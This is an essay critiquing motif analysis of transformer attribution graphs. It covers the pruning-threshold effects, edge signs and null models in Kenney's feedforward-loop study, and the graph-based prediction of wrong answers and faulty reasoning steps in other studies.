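The edges of an attribution graph vary in strength and most are weak, whereas a transcription factor in a gene network either regulates a gene or does not. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the model behind the graph can be viewed as one very large, fully connected network. If every permitted edge counted, nearly every permitted set of three nodes would be a feedforward loop. The number of loops in a published graph therefore depends heavily on the pruning threshold.

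The threshold also changes the comparison with random graphs. In the calculation based on density, the ratio of loops in ordered and unordered graphs is

(4/3) / (1 - p/2)³

This value is 1.6 when 10% of the permitted pairs have edges and 3.9 when 60% do. A denser graph's loops would therefore look more exceptional, even if its edges were random apart from their direction.

Kenney tested several thresholds on one graph and found cosine similarities of 0.84 to 0.99 between the resulting profiles. The low of 0.84 is below both the lowest similarity between tasks and the lowest between models. A comparison between two groups of graphs is hard to interpret unless both use the same pruning rule and have similar densities.

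The choice of transcoder also affects motif counts. Kenney compared graphs from cross-layer and per-layer transcoders for 21 prompts on Claude Haiku. The average motif profiles had a cosine similarity of 0.981, but the most enriched pattern changed. It was the feedforward loop on all 21 prompts with per-layer transcoders, and the chain on 13 with cross-layer ones. The excess of loops on each prompt was also almost uncorrelated between the two methods. Any prompt-specific information in the profile was apparently lost when the transcoder changed.

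Repeated features, like the chain of Copenhagen features in a per-layer graph, could explain part of the shift. If five copies of a feature each affect all the later copies and the same output, any three of these six nodes form a feedforward loop. The graph then contains 20 loops, even though the copies all represent a single idea.

Among the strongest loops that Kenney describes in the Dallas graph, one joins the token "state" to features for it in layers 1 and 2, and another carries the idea of a capital through layers 14, 15 and 16. All six loops described contain at least two nodes that represent the same word or idea. Merging such nodes before counting would show how many loops connect different ideas.

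### Signs

Kenney's census also doesn't distinguish positive edges from negative ones. *Book Review*, a review of Uri Alon's textbook on biological circuits, notes that feedforward loops come in eight types once activation and repression are distinguished. Half are coherent, and the other half are incoherent, meaning that their direct and indirect effects oppose each other.

The Dallas graph contains both coherent and incoherent feedforward loops. In the loop for the idea of a capital, the path through layer 15 promotes the feature in layer 16, while the direct edge from layer 14 suppresses it. Counting this loop together with the coherent ones hides that its two routes have opposite effects.

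Coherent loops need their own comparison with chance. If a fraction f of edges are positive and the signs are independent, the expected share of coherent loops is

(1 + (2f - 1)³) / 2

If 80 percent of edges were positive, 61 percent of loops would be coherent by chance, and with 90 percent positive edges the figure would be 76 percent. If three-quarters of the loops in a graph were coherent, that could therefore be well above chance or no more than expected by chance, depending on the share of positive edges.

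Pruning can also distort the share of coherent loops. Lindsey and colleagues often saw late features that suppress the word the model is about to produce, including one that lowers the logit of "Austin". Removing weak negative edges from a graph would make its remaining loops look more coherent than they are.

### Loops that filter nothing

Kenney suggests that the loops may allow a feature to become active only when evidence arrives by both routes. In the bomb graph, the model would then refuse only when "make" and "bomb" occur together. Kenney calls the resemblance to the biological filter suggestive but leaves open whether the loops in transformers work this way.

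The graph gives little support for this idea. A forward pass has no time delay like the one behind the biological filter, and the inputs to a feature add up. Suppose that X contributes 2 to Z directly and 1 through Y. The loop has an AND gate if Z needs an input of at least 2.5 to become active, but an OR gate if Z needs only 0.5, so we can't tell which gate it has from the wiring alone.

Both routes in a feed-forward loop start from the same feature, even when Z needs both. A loop from "make" to a refusal feature can't detect the word "bomb" unless "bomb" feeds into it from outside. A fan-in, where separate sources converge on one feature, is a more natural way to combine two words. The model might also combine them through attention, which the graph treats as fixed.

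Direct routes also form easily in a transformer. Lindsey and colleagues explain that a feature can affect features in any later layer through the residual stream, and that cross-layer transcoders make these long edges more prominent. A loop may therefore be little more than a chain with the shortcuts the architecture provides. To find out whether the model relies on both routes, a researcher would have to block each one separately in the original model and measure the effect on Z.

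### What a claim about a graph should declare

The workshop paper *A Path Already Walked* gives a checklist that would have exposed most of these problems. A claim about a transformer's graph should state what the nodes are, how effects become edges, which prompts define the graph, what null model it uses and which behaviour the graph should predict. Otherwise, the paper warns, the results mainly reflect preprocessing choices. Applied to Kenney's study, the checklist looks like this:

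| Requirement | Kenney's study |
|---|---|
| Nodes | Mostly features from several kinds of dictionary, after pruning |
| Edges | Direct effects that survive pruning, with signs ignored in the counts |
| Prompts | 99 public graphs in nine coarse categories |
| Null model | Said to keep edge counts and layer order, but the figures imply that order was lost |
| Behaviour to predict | None |

The paper recommends that random graphs preserve layer order, density and each node's number of edges. It also recommends that researchers report how much their results depend on the threshold, and use separate data to discover a pattern and to test it.

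One proposed test of motif analysis is to calculate motif profiles for a set of fine-tuned models and check whether models with similar behaviour have similar profiles. Motif analysis fails the test if the differences between profiles disappear under a properly calibrated null model. A related protocol for attention heads also requires a graph statistic to predict the results of new patching experiments better than a simple count of components does.

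The requirement to predict a behaviour may be the most useful of these, because a high Z-score is weak evidence of what a motif does.

### Predicting wrong answers

Two studies have tested whether the structure of an attribution graph can be used to predict whether a model's answer is correct. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, studied questions that a model answers with the help of retrieved documents. For each of three sets of questions, they built graphs for 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers by Llama 3 8B. Each node in these graphs is a token position at one layer, with the effects of its individual features added together.

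Graphs for correct answers had longer paths and more connections, and depended less on a single central node. They also had fewer sets of three nodes with no edges between them and more "branch" patterns. Guo and colleagues define a branch as two nodes that point to a third (a fan-in) but later interpret it as a node that sends information to several others (a fan-out), so it is unclear what the higher branch count means.

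The study reports each pattern as a share of all sets of three nodes and doesn't compare these shares with those in random graphs. Some of the differences in the shares may therefore simply reflect the finding that correct answers had denser graphs. In a random directed graph, raising the density from 5 to 6 percent lowers the expected share of unconnected sets from 74 to 69 percent, even though the edges are still placed at random.

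Guo and colleagues then trained a neural network to recognise wrong answers from the graphs. On balanced test sets, it was on average 11.53 percent more accurate than a baseline in which Llama judged its own answer. It isn't clear whether this means percentage points or a relative improvement.

The baseline was not trained on labelled examples, while the graph method learned from 500 for each set of questions. A fairer comparison would train a simple classifier on the same examples, using only measures such as answer length and the number of edges. Simple measures can be informative. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) analysed graphs of written reasoning steps, not of internal features. When the reasoning was correct, a step's relative position in the text accounted for 54.9 percent of the importance the analysis assigned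 to its measures.

The graphs also suggested a way to improve the answers. Wrong answers seemed to rely on the retrieved documents too early, so Guo and colleagues weakened attention to them in the early layers and strengthened attention within the question. In later layers, they strengthened the link between the question and the answer. Accuracy on a set of 667 questions rose from 56.5 to 61.6 percent (about 34 more correct answers). However, they had apparently used the same set to identify the problem, so the gain on new questions could be smaller. They based the change on how much influence passed between groups of tokens, not on the three-node patterns.

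### Predicting faulty reasoning steps

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) used features as nodes and compared their method with more baselines. They replaced the MLPs of Llama 3.1 8B with per-layer transcoders and built an attribution graph for each step of the model's written reasoning. A classifier then used measurements of the graph to predict whether the step was correct.

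The table gives the AUROC, the chance that the classifier assigns a higher error score to a randomly chosen wrong step than to a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing would give 50 percent.

| Task | Graph classifier | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean logic | 75.9 | 58.8 |
| Arithmetic | 92.5 | 76.5 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 70.2 | 62.6 |

The graph classifier had the highest score on all three tasks. The best baselines use only the model's output scores and need little or no training. Zhao and colleagues also trained classifiers on the model's average internal activity during each step, but these reached only 53 to 56 percent. That is low for methods with access to the same internal computation, so a better choice of activity might narrow the gap with the graph classifier.

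The method was much less useful for flagging errors than might be expected from its AUROC on arithmetic. To catch 95 percent of the wrong steps, it would also flag 37 percent of the correct steps in arithmetic and 80 percent in the school maths problems. The researchers consider the method too computationally demanding for routine use and present it as a way to study errors.

The patterns a classifier learned on one task did not transfer well to others. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 57.0 on school maths, and one trained on Boolean logic scored 44.4, which is worse than guessing. A classifier trained on all three tasks did nearly as well on arithmetic as one trained only on arithmetic, and slightly better on school maths than one trained only on school maths. Faulty reasoning may not have a single characteristic wiring pattern, although one classifier can learn several.

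Most relevant to motifs is a test of which measurements the classifier needed. Zhao and colleagues divided them into three groups and removed one group at a time on the arithmetic task:

| Measurements available | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All | 92.47 |
| Without topology, such as density and how central each node is | 90.89 |
| Without overall statistics, such as the number of active features and the model's confidence | 89.62 |
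| Without the strength of features' activations and influence | 88.31 |

Topology mattered least of the groups tested. The test may understate its value, because removing a group measures only the information missing from the other groups, and graph density is probably related to the number of active features. Still, the result gives no reason to expect wiring patterns alone to predict errors better than the activity of the features they connect.

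The team also used the classifier to correct a mistake. When evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model computed 5 + 9 = 14 but then multiplied by 7 too early. The classifier flagged this step, and its most important graph measurements led the researchers to an unusually active last-layer feature associated with multiplication. Setting that feature to zero made the model add 7 first and reach the right answer, 147.
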